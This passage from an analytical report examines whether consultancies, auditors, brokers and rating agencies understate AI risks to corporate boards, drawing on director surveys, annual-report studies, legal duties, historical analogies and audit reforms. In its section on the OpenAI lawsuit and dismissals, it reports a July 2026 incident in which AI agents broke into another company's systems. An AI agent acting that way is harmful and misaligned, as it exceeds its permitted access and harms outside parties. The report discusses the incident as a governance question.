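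### Errors in the firms' own AI-assisted reports

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded a government contract worth about A$440,000 ($290,000) after a university researcher found that its report cited publications that did not exist. Deloitte had used a generative AI model for some of the work. It corrected the report, and the government kept the recommendations.

Germer (2026) argues in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* that recent failures by large firms to control AI hallucinations (invented facts) support deeper concerns about using AI in auditing. The introduction to *Big Four business models face moment of reckoning with rise of AI*, an opinion article by Lane (2026), mentions several scandals over Big Four consultants who relied heavily on AI. Lane runs a company called Speeki and predicts that smaller firms will take the Big Four's clients, so the article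 is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

Invented references show that people who advise others on checking AI sometimes fail to check it themselves. They do not show that a firm understates risks, because a false source can support an alarming conclusion as easily as a comforting one. Henderson and Smith warn boards about this kind of polished but inaccurate work, and say that people remain accountable for what they ask AI to do. Less than a year after the refund, Deloitte's American firm was advertising its expanded AI assurance services. A client considering them could reasonably ask what Deloitte has changed in its own checks since the refund.

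## What boards are told about advanced AI, and whether the earlier cases apply

A consultancy's published guide shows what it is willing to tell any board, but directors also learn about AI from their own executives, other companies and the news. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much directors know and who briefs them. Most of these surveys come from accounting firms, consultancies and brokers, which sell the training, advice or insurance that a worried board might buy.

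### What directors know and how often they discuss AI

PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026) covers about 600 directors of American listed companies. 71% of them named AI as the skill their board most needed to strengthen, more than twice the share for any other skill. Yet only 27% called specialised expertise, such as knowledge of AI or cybersecurity, very important in a new director, while 81% said the same of a good fit with the board's culture. In PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025), 38% of the 638 respondents thought their board received too little education about AI, and 16% said their board planned to add AI expertise within a year.

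Company filings also support this, and they are not subject to the bias a survey firm can introduce through its choice of questions. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025, while the share with cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, reviewed more than 3,000 American companies and found that only 245, about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI (Morrison, *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations*, 2026). Some of the other boards may oversee AI without disclosing it.

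*The Board's AI Moment* (2026), by the consulting firm Protiviti, is based on answers from 772 directors and executives around the world in late 2025. It found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting, 19% discussed it only if management raised it, and 13% rarely discussed it. Where companies reported high returns from AI, 63% of boards discussed it at every meeting, compared with 13% where returns were low. Protiviti recommends making AI a standing agenda item. However, this gap does not show that discussion raises returns, because a company that has invested heavily in AI has more to discuss, and its leaders have more reason to believe that they spent the money well.

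Boards may also spend more of that time on growth than on danger, although in Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, slightly more directors expected AI to affect their agenda through cybersecurity and data governance (45%) than through strategy and growth (41%).

### Who briefs directors

Protiviti also asked how directors and executives were improving their knowledge of AI. They could choose several answers.

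| Source of knowledge | Directors | Executives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 55% | 55% |
| Management briefings | 46% | 44% |
| Ongoing board education | 37% | 31% |
| Intelligence on the industry and competitors | 34% | 47% |
| Guest speakers and outside advisers | 34% | 39% |
| Peers | 31% | 41% |

Directors seem to depend less on advisers for AI than pension trustees did for climate scenarios, since about two thirds did not mention outside advisers. However, advisers also reach directors indirectly. An executive may repeat a consultancy's views in a management briefing, and a director who studies AI alone may read a Big Four guide. Protiviti asked only about strategy, market opportunities and investments, so directors may get warnings about AI elsewhere.

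In PwC's 2026 survey, 82% of directors saw room to improve board materials in general. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, reports that directors also have a low opinion of the information behind their companies' AI strategy. Hodge warns that companies could waste their AI investments, which is a different problem from underestimating severe harm.

### The dangers that surveys ask about

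When PwC asked directors to choose up to three AI risks that concerned them, 69% included cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property. Other answers included large investments without clear returns and people relying too much on AI. Willis, WTW's insurance broking business, and the law firm Reed Smith ran a worldwide survey. In it, 56% of all respondents and 71% of those in North America rated AI a very or extremely important risk for directors and officers. Half of all respondents named errors and misinformation from AI as a concern. Ruiz (2026), in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, adds that many boards lack AI skills and adequate insurance, which WTW sells.

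Survey respondents can choose only from the answers they are given. PwC's 2025 survey of directors offered ten, and the most common choices were keeping pace with AI (43%), using it responsibly (22%) and dealing with cybersecurity, privacy or similar risks (19%). None of the ten expressly mentioned loss of human control or severe misuse, though "responsible use" could include them, and no more than 3% of directors chose "other concern". The survey also asked which crises companies had rehearsed. The most common was a cybersecurity breach (81%), but a serious AI failure was not among the options.

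These lists are direct evidence about advisers because they show which dangers a firm thought worth asking about, but the evidence is weak because a questionnaire has to be short and may omit dangers the firm takes seriously. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* tells boards to oversee risks, but describes the task as overseeing "the risks and controls that let AI scale". This fits the prediction that consultancies discuss a danger more readily when the remedy lets the client go ahead with its plans.

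### AI risks in annual reports

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rise in more than 30,000 American filings, from 4% of companies for 2020 to 43% for 2024. That study received public research money from the Netherlands.

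The share of S&P 500 companies that mention AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025, according to PR Newswire. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a similar shift after 2023 among companies in the S&P Europe 350.

The table gives the share of British reports that mentioned each kind of AI risk.

| Kind of AI risk | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic or competitive | 1.7% | 27.4% |
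| Cybersecurity | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| Operational or technical | 1.6% | 24.2% |
| Regulatory | 1.5% | 20.5% |
| Reputational or ethical | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Suppliers | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| False information, including deepfakes | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Effects on workers | 0.3% | 8.5% |
| Environmental | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| National security | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The AI model identified risks fairly reliably. When Jaworski and Sutton checked 474 passages by hand, 82% of those the model labelled as risks were correct, and it found 97% of the real ones. Sorting risks into kinds was much harder. The model's categories and the human checker's had an average overlap of only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences in the table mean little. Other researchers also sort risks differently. Fortune (2025) reports that in S&P 500 filings, reputational risk was the most common, at 38%, and one in five companies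 mentioned cybersecurity.

Most of the British disclosures contain little information. Jaworski and Sutton called a disclosure substantive if it explained how the harm could happen and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, only 67 of the 643 reports that mentioned AI risk met this standard, and those 67 made up 4.3% of all reports. A typical company named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining what might go wrong or what it was doing about it.

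Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI risk statements of 50 American companies. Many mentioned cyberattacks and fraud, but none mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or risks from interactions between AI agents. The 50 included Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which develop advanced models. Only 20 were a random sample of all the companies that mentioned AI risk, so up to about 14% of those companies could mention dangerous capabilities or agent interactions even though none of the 20 did. The statements cover 2024, and companies may have become more specific since.

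An annual report shows what a company tells investors, not what advisers told its board. Directors may have heard a detailed warning and left it out of the report because they feared a lawsuit or thought the danger too small to matter to shareholders. These counts are therefore only indirect evidence of what advisers said, though they make it hard to argue that large companies have not noticed AI risk at all.

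### Directors' duty to oversee major risks

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts define directors' duty of oversight narrowly. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision and later cases, shareholders must prove that directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems or by consciously ignoring the one they had.

Few shareholders succeed in suing directors for failures of oversight, but in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) Delaware's highest court let a lawsuit against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell go ahead. Contaminated ice cream had killed three people, and the board allegedly had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Delaware courts treat misjudging a business risk differently, and in 2009 one dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to oversee the bank's exposure to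 subprime mortgages.

If courts treat AI the same way, the duty will apply most clearly where an AI failure could injure people or break the law in the company's main business, as with the software that steers a carmaker's cars. A board that never asked about the safety of that software would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's, but a board that asked and believed a poor answer would probably be safe from this kind of lawsuit.

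Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert chosen with reasonable care, even if the expert turns out to be wrong. This gives boards a reason to pay for advice on AI, but much less reason to check whether it is good.

British directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence under the Companies Act 2006. The standard depends on both what anyone in the job should know and what the particular director knows, so an AI expert on a board has to meet a higher one. Directors can delegate work but still have to supervise it. The Act also requires most large companies to describe their principal risks in the annual report.

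For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must also declare whether their most important internal controls worked. Jaworski and Sutton think this may lead to more concrete statements about AI. The requirement will not affect companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms. Only 6.4% of reports from AIM companies mentioned AI risk in 2025, compared with 57.8% on the main market.

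Law firms also advise companies on what they say publicly about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a 2024 guide by Alston & Bird, which covers securities filings, SEC enforcement and lawsuits by shareholders who say a company did not warn them properly. Concern about such lawsuits may help explain what companies disclose. The 50 filings contained an average of 11 sentences about the legal risks of AI, but only five about risks to society.

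### Which earlier cases resemble advice on AI

The argument that advisers understate advanced AI risk relies largely on similarities with earlier risks. The table separates what is known about AI from what is inferred from other fields.

| Condition | Evidence about AI | Inference from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Little loss history | Insurers lack claims data, and only four of the 9,821 British reports describe harm that AI had caused | Advisers may treat a quiet record as safety, as some insurers did with malware |
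| Advisers with a stake in adoption | Consultancies install AI and work with its developers | They may avoid advice that would stop a sale, as rating agencies did |
| Clients who cannot check | Most directors say their boards need stronger AI skills | Poor advice may go unnoticed, as it did among pension trustees |
| Losses that could fall on many at once | British companies name the same few AI suppliers | Advisers may neglect correlated losses, as they did with structured debt |

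The middle column shows that the conditions exist, but not that they have led advisers to understate the risk. The only direct evidence of understatement is some incomplete guides and questionnaires, and Lior's interviews about brokers who reassured clients. Those interviews concerned ordinary AI losses. No study has compared a large sample of private advice on AI with the evidence available at the time.

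Shared suppliers are the best documented of these conditions. In 2025 about 300 British reports mentioned an outside supplier of AI. Of these, 98 named Microsoft, 47 Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI. A fault at one supplier could therefore affect many of the reporting companies, but it might only stop an AI office assistant from working for a day.

Credit ratings provide the strongest evidence that fees led advisers to understate a risk, but they are a poor comparison for advice on AI. Issuers needed a high rating to sell their bonds, but companies don't need a consultancy's approval to adopt AI. Griffin and Tang compared CDO ratings with a model's calculations. Investigators could not check a consultancy's advice on AI in the same way, because there is no accepted model of severe AI harm.

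Climate advice to pension funds is a closer match for advanced AI, because shared ignorance explained the low figures better than fees did. A consultant who learns about AI mainly from clients and product training could also leave out severe harm without meaning to reassure anyone. Pension trustees received a number they could question, but the KPMG and EY guides give boards lists of risks without probabilities. If advisers are wrong about advanced AI, they are therefore more likely to have left out a risk than to have given a low estimate of it.

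As with the year 2000 problem, consultants sell both the warning about advanced AI and the remedy. The comparison suggests they will exaggerate the risks they can fix. The same firm could then tell a board too much about chatbot errors and too little about loss of control.

### Public warnings from AI developers

Boards can learn that advanced AI may be dangerous without relying on advisers. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. A school district that bought synthetic CDOs in 2006 had no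 comparable public warning from the firm that sold them.

This weakens the analogy, because an adviser cannot easily keep a board ignorant of something the board's own suppliers announce. A developer's warning may also be self-serving, since it makes the product sound powerful and may strengthen the case for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But many of the letter's signatories could lose money if development slowed, which makes their concern harder to dismiss as marketing.

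The warnings are much less useful for deciding what a particular company should do, because both the letter and Amodei's proposals are about government policy. A hospital board that reads them learns that people who build AI are worried, but not whether to let an AI agent order medicines. An adviser is supposed to explain what the warnings mean for that decision.

Securities filings are closer to what a board needs because they describe risks to a business, but those for 2024 were vague. Meta wrote that there were "significant risks" in developing AI and no assurance that AI would benefit the business. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies often blamed possible harm on other people's misuse and rarely acknowledged their own part in it. A director who read only these filings would get a milder impression of the risks than one who read the employees' letter.

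### When specialists disagree

Specialists disagree about how quickly advanced AI will change society and which defences matter most, so it is hard to say which advice understates the risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those abilities.

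A consultant who tells a board this is reporting a serious view, even if other specialists are more alarmed. But the consultant would understate the risk by presenting that view as settled, or by using it to justify leaving out severe harm. Kapoor and colleagues do not support leaving it out, since they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

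Suppose five specialists put the chance of a severe AI disaster in the next decade at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 20%. The median is 2% and the mean is 6.5%. A consultant who reports "about 2%" gives the board a reasonable midpoint but hides a 200-fold disagreement. Quoting only the 20% figure also hides it. The board needs the range, and some idea of why the specialists differ, to decide which precautions would be worth their cost.

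Disagreement makes it harder to show that an adviser's figure is too low, but it does not justify presenting that figure as more certain than it is. Mercer did this with its climate figures, and that criticism did not depend on knowing the true cost of warming.

### Harm to people outside the company

Much of the harm from advanced AI would fall on people who never hired an adviser. Suppose a chemical company is worth £2 billion, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses AI to sabotage its plant and causes £50 billion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than £2 billion, so their expected loss is £2 million a year. The total expected damage is £50 million a year. A consultant who reports only the £2 million has described the shareholders' risk correctly but left out 96% of the expected harm.

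Under the definition used for the earlier cases, this advice understates the risk if the board asked how dangerous the plant was, but not if it asked only about losses to shareholders. Even a perfectly informed board might spend too little on preventing harm that the company would not have to pay for, so better advice to companies would not be enough to protect the public. Liability law and safety rules can make a company consider more of that harm, but a bankrupt company cannot pay for all of it.

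Investors in structured debt were also not parties to the contract between issuer and rating agency, but they received the ratings and could refuse to buy. Someone who lives near a plant may never see the consultant's report on it.

In 2025, only 20% of British energy companies' reports mentioned any AI risk, according to Jaworski and Sutton, even though people outside the industry could suffer badly if something went wrong. These companies also reported using little AI, which may explain why few of them discussed its risks. But criminals can use AI to attack a power company even if the company doesn't use AI itself.

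### Whether the OpenAI lawsuit changed advice

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. For boards, loss of control had been a warning about the future. The lawsuit makes it a possible source of legal claims, and companies already discuss legal claims more readily than other AI risks.

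It is too early to tell whether advisers have changed what they say. Much of the evidence about boards predates the attack. Protiviti's survey took place in late 2025, and the British annual reports run only to April 2026. *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reports that boards expected keeping pace with AI and other new technologies to be their most significant challenge. Keeping pace with AI had also been the top AI concern in PwC's survey a year earlier. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so comparing them cannot rule out a change, but it shows no sign of one.

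EY's November briefing on the White House Accord covered superintelligence, but the agreement may have prompted the briefing, whether or not the attack also influenced it.

A better test would compare guides that the same firms published before and after July 2026. If the share that discussed loss of control rose from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 guides from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the guides were independent. Pairing each firm's earlier and later guides could require fewer. American annual filings for 2026, most of which will appear in early 2027, should give an earlier indication, though only of what companies disclose. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison later to see whether any change lasted, because concern about malware in property insurance faded within two years of NotPetya.

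## Changing who chooses, pays and checks advisers

Advisers may play down a danger to keep a client, or they may not know about it, and these problems need different remedies. Most reforms have tackled the first problem by taking the choice of adviser away from the company being examined, changing who pays, or limiting how long an adviser can stay. In the Gujarat experiment, such changes made pollution auditors far more truthful. National reforms of this kind have had weaker results, and one never started.

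### Assigned rating agencies

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, HousingWire reported. The amendment would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new structured security, so that issuers could no longer pick the most generous agency.

Congress then weakened the plan. The final version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, gave the SEC two years to study the idea. After that, the SEC "shall" set up an assignment system as it finds "necessary or appropriate", which left it room to do nothing. If it did set one up, it had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one.

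The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff compared three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing programme for sharing information with rival agencies, and paying agencies differently. They recommended a roundtable, which took place the following May. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* (2013) lists a panel for each option. The SEC never put an assignment system into effect.

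Industry opponents called the Senate's system costly and untested, and argued that every way of paying for ratings creates some conflict of interest. Assignment would also not have changed the agencies' shared assumptions about house prices. But it would have made it much harder for a banker to get a AAA rating by threatening to go elsewhere, a tactic Kolchinsky described at Moody's.

### Who should pay for ratings

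Pagano and Volpin would rather have investors pay for ratings than issuers. But once one investor has bought a rating, others can learn it for free, so the agency may not earn enough to do careful work. Their second choice is to make issuers pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the rating, and to ban them from shopping around. They doubt that this would be enough, because issuers could compare the agencies' models and still favour the most lenient agency.

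A more basic objection is that some investors want inflated ratings. Calomiris's *The Debasement of Ratings* cites Moody's figures showing that, as of December 2005, CDO tranches rated Baa had a 20% chance of default within five years, compared with 2% for company bonds with the same rating. Professional investors could have known this and bought anyway. A fund manager who must buy bonds with a certain rating can earn a higher yield by choosing a riskier bond that has it, and the fund's clients may not notice.

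Calomiris goes too far in denying that issuers' fees led to inflated ratings. The Wisconsin school districts gained nothing from a flattering description of the CDOs they bought, and one agency's ratings department was more generous than its own surveillance department. But the private ratings that American life insurers buy support his view, because the investor pays for them and they still seem too high.

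Calomiris proposes tying a rating agency's fees to how well it predicts defaults. This should work for ordinary company bonds, but much less well for rare losses. Suppose an agency gives 100 securities a 0.1% chance of default within five years, when the true chance is 1%. If defaults are independent, there is a 37% chance that none default and the agency keeps its full fee. If the securities can all fail together, the chance of no defaults is even higher, but many may default in the same year.

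### Assigned auditors in South Korea

South Korea has tried having a regulator assign auditors to companies, an approach the United States studied for rating agencies but did not try. Listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses one for the next three. The regulator also assigns auditors to companies with particular problems, such as three years of operating losses. By 2021 just over half of listed companies had an assigned auditor, according to Asia Economy's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*.

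The six-plus-three-year cycle raises audit fees because companies that cannot switch auditors have little power to bargain. Among companies in the cycle, the average fee rose by 69% between 2019 and 2021, while the hours worked rose by only 29%.

The benefit is harder to establish. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) studied an earlier version of the system, in which the regulator chose auditors only for certain companies, and found no improvement in audit quality while those companies had assigned auditors. *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (Kim and Kim) found that the present system is associated with better reporting, measured mainly by how far companies smooth their profits from year to year.

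A study by the Korean Accounting Association may help explain the difference. Most of the improvement it found came in the year before the regulator's auditor arrived, probably because the outgoing auditor became stricter knowing that a successor would soon review the accounts. Companies argue that replacing the auditor is therefore enough, and that the regulator does not need to choose the new one. That inference is reasonable, even though the companies want lower fees.

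Korea plans to review the whole system in 2028. In September 2025 it let three companies with strong audit committees postpone auditor assignment by three years (Asia Economy's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*). Korea's cycle changes who picks the auditor, but it doesn't include the repeat measurements and accuracy bonus used in Gujarat. This may be why its effect is less obvious.

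### Changing auditors and limiting their other work

The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The partner in charge must change after at most seven years.

A new audit firm focuses on some different matters from its predecessor. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, examined 6,103 annual audit reports from 29 European countries. On average, 37% of the key audit matters were new after a change of firm, compared with 22% after a change of partner and 19% when neither changed. The total number of matters barely changed, because new firms dropped about as many topics as they added. A new firm can therefore find a risk that the old one missed, but it can also overlook one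 that the old one was watching.

Rotation also has drawbacks. De Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld studied the Netherlands in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* (2020), where 74 of 114 listed companies changed audit firm between 2012 and 2016. They concluded that errors are more likely in a new auditor's first year. New auditors also cut their fees for the largest companies by an average of 9.4% in that year, although they had more to learn.

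The Dutch results also complicate the Korean ones. In an auditor's last year, the chance that a company would issue a profit warning or write down an asset was about 7%, compared with 17% in an ordinary year. Auditors who are about to leave may make less effort, rather than clearing up problems before a successor arrives. However, de Jong and colleagues tested several possible signs of strictness and most showed no link with rotation, so this result could be a coincidence.

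The EU also hoped that rotation would weaken the Big Four. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* estimates that rotation's effect on concentration was "limited or absent". ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* found that auditors became more independent but that the Big Four kept a high market share.

Limits on consulting target a different source of pressure, the extra money an auditor can earn from a satisfied client. The Netherlands has banned auditors from selling other services to listed audit clients since 2013. In Federsel's sample, such services made up an average of 16% of what companies paid their auditors, so even a complete ban would leave in place the audit fee, which is most of the money. A ban can also leave a company with few firms to choose from, since any of the Big Four that already advises it may have to give up that work before becoming its auditor.

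A board can impose a similar ban itself by hiring one firm to install its AI agents and another to check them.

### British reform in 2026

The British government promised to reform auditing after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. The proposed bill would have created a regulator with stronger powers, extended stricter rules to more companies considered important, and held directors to account for their reporting duties, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill*.

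In January 2026 the UK government dropped its audit reform legislation. McDougall (2026), in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, gave three reasons: some of the reforms would raise companies' costs, audits had already improved, and Parliament was short of time. The government still intends to give the existing regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, a proper legal basis eventually. Shareholder and business groups replied that the decision made companies more likely to collapse without adequate warning (Bloomberg Law, *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses*, 2026). Both sides could be right, since audits can improve and still fail to warn of another collapse like Carillion's.

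Investment consultants have faced lighter reforms. After its 2018 inquiry, the CMA made pension trustees set objectives for their consultants and seek competing bids before delegating decisions about a fifth or more of their assets. These rules help trustees who want better advice, but competition gives consultants even more reason to tell trustees good news if that is what they want to hear. The CMA also recommended that the FCA regulate consultants' main activities, but in 2024 Keen and colleagues still described consultants' climate advice as unregulated. McDougall's letter deals only with audit and corporate governance.

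### Remedies for shared ignorance

When advisers share a faulty model, regulators can require them to consider a scenario that the model leaves out, but the scenario has to come from outside the advisers' usual data. Before 2008, subprime mortgage models tested the effect of falling house prices using about ten years of history. According to Calomiris, the only recession in those years was in 2001, when house prices rose strongly. Earlier data would have shown that prices usually stagnated or fell in a recession.

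Some of this knowledge already existed inside the industry. In April 2004 David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, warned a superior about loans to borrowers who did not have to document their income. He pointed out that the company had called such loans "dangerous" in 1990 and stopped buying them. A regulator that asks each firm for its worst experience, and then tests every firm against all of those experiences, can spread knowledge that would otherwise stay in one department.

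Required scenarios can also spread a mistake, as the central banks' climate scenarios did. Publishing a scenario's data and assumptions makes such a mistake easier to catch.

Pagano and Volpin make a similar case for structured debt. They describe a security backed by 3,949 subprime mortgages. Only about 20 of the prospectus's 555 pages described the loans, and they gave averages and totals, so an investor could not test what would happen to each loan if house prices fell. Pagano and Volpin would make issuers publish the data for every loan, since a regulator's list of required statistics would soon be out of date. They accept that many investors could not analyse the data and would stop buying, at least until independent analysts offered to do it for them.

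### Duties to state a risk

If insurers had to state whether their policies cover AI losses, as Lloyd's required for cyber losses, clients would know whether those losses were covered, but many insurers would probably choose to exclude them.

Congress imposed a comparable duty on rating agencies in 2010. Agencies must assess the probability of default, publish what each grade means, and apply each grade consistently across all types of security. Congress was targeting gaps like the one between Baa CDOs and Baa company bonds. An agency may still use separate sets of symbols for different types of security, and it can still put a bond in the wrong grade even when the grades are clearly defined.

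Disclosure duties also tend to produce vague text, such as most of what British companies write about AI in their compulsory risk statements. A useful rule would require information that readers can check, such as whether an insurance policy covers injuries caused by another company's AI.

### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, one of the first laws on AI auditing. An employer that uses certain software to score or rank candidates must get an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The employer or the software's supplier normally chooses and pays the auditor.

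If the software selects 40% of men and 24% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 24/40, or 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post 0.6 and keep using the software, though it may face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices telling candidates about the software. But 18 out of 391, or about 5%, is not a compliance rate, because the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit doesn't use such software, has decided that the law does not cover it, or is breaking the law. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law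 does not apply, so the posted audits probably look better than audits of the other employers' software would.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Outside audits of AI developers

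Auditing a leading AI developer is much harder than calculating a bias ratio, because the auditor has to judge dangers that have not yet caused a disaster. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (law signed in 2025) | The developer, if it wants one | Not specified | Not specified | The public, through the developer's summary |
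| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary, 2025) | The developer, with exceptions | Normally the developer | Enough to test the model properly | The EU's AI Office |
| EU AI Act (law passed in 2024) | The European Commission, if it decides to investigate | Presumably the Commission | The model and, if necessary, its source code | The Commission |
| Anthropic and Accenture (agreement of 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard |

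California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require an outside audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor for a yearly audit from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would make outside testing compulsory.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers receive some protection in court. If these bodies competed for business, developers could look for the most lenient one, as issuers of CDOs did. The state could prevent this by assigning each developer a certifier and collecting the fee itself, as the Gujarat researchers did.

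A confidential report can help a developer fix a fault, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model can't use it. Publishing the full report could teach criminals how to misuse the model. A reasonable compromise is to send the full report to a regulator and let the evaluator, instead of the developer, write the public summary.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. Matthew Lee, a finance executive at Lehman, told Ernst & Young about the $50 billion that the bank had moved off its balance sheet. An evaluator inside an AI developer will often need an employee like Lee to explain which records to ask for.

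In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

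Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July attack by its AI agents. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement, and urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

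OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. A developer has good reasons to restrict some information, such as passwords or details that would help someone steal a model. METR also published a detailed report in August, so OpenAI did not keep the investigation secret. But fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Someone who has read Korbak's account may ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question, or may not answer at all.

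SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. As signed, it does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR, though other laws might protect employees who make them. Contracts could fill some of this gap by specifying which staff evaluators may question without permission and what information those staff must withhold. Someone other than the developer's managers should settle disputes about information the contract does not clearly address.

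### Questions for a board to ask

A board can use some of these remedies without a new law. Most of the questions below suit any adviser, but a few are for particular roles.

- What will your firm earn if we go ahead, if we wait a year, and if we drop the project? An adviser who earns money only if the project goes ahead may still be right, but the board should get a second opinion from someone who does not.
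- Who else pays you in connection with this decision? The answer should include AI developers, insurers and any company in which the adviser has a stake.
- How many advisers did we consult, and what did the others conclude? This is a question for the company's own executives, and the board should see every report, including drafts that they rejected.
- What range do published estimates cover, and why is yours where it is? If the adviser gives a single figure, the board should ask for the highest and lowest credible ones and the main reason they differ.
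- Which dangers did you leave out? For AI, the board should ask specifically about severe misuse, loss of control and a fault at a shared supplier. "We could not estimate it" is an acceptable answer if it appears in the report.
- Whose model and data did you use, and who else uses them? If several advisers share a model, the board should look for one who does not use it.
- Does each of our insurance policies expressly cover or exclude this loss? A broker who thinks the client is covered should say so in writing and point to the clause.
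- What did you ask to see, and who refused? An auditor or evaluator should answer this without the company's executives in the room.
- What result in the next 12 months would make you change your advice? The board can put the answer in its minutes and ask again a year later.
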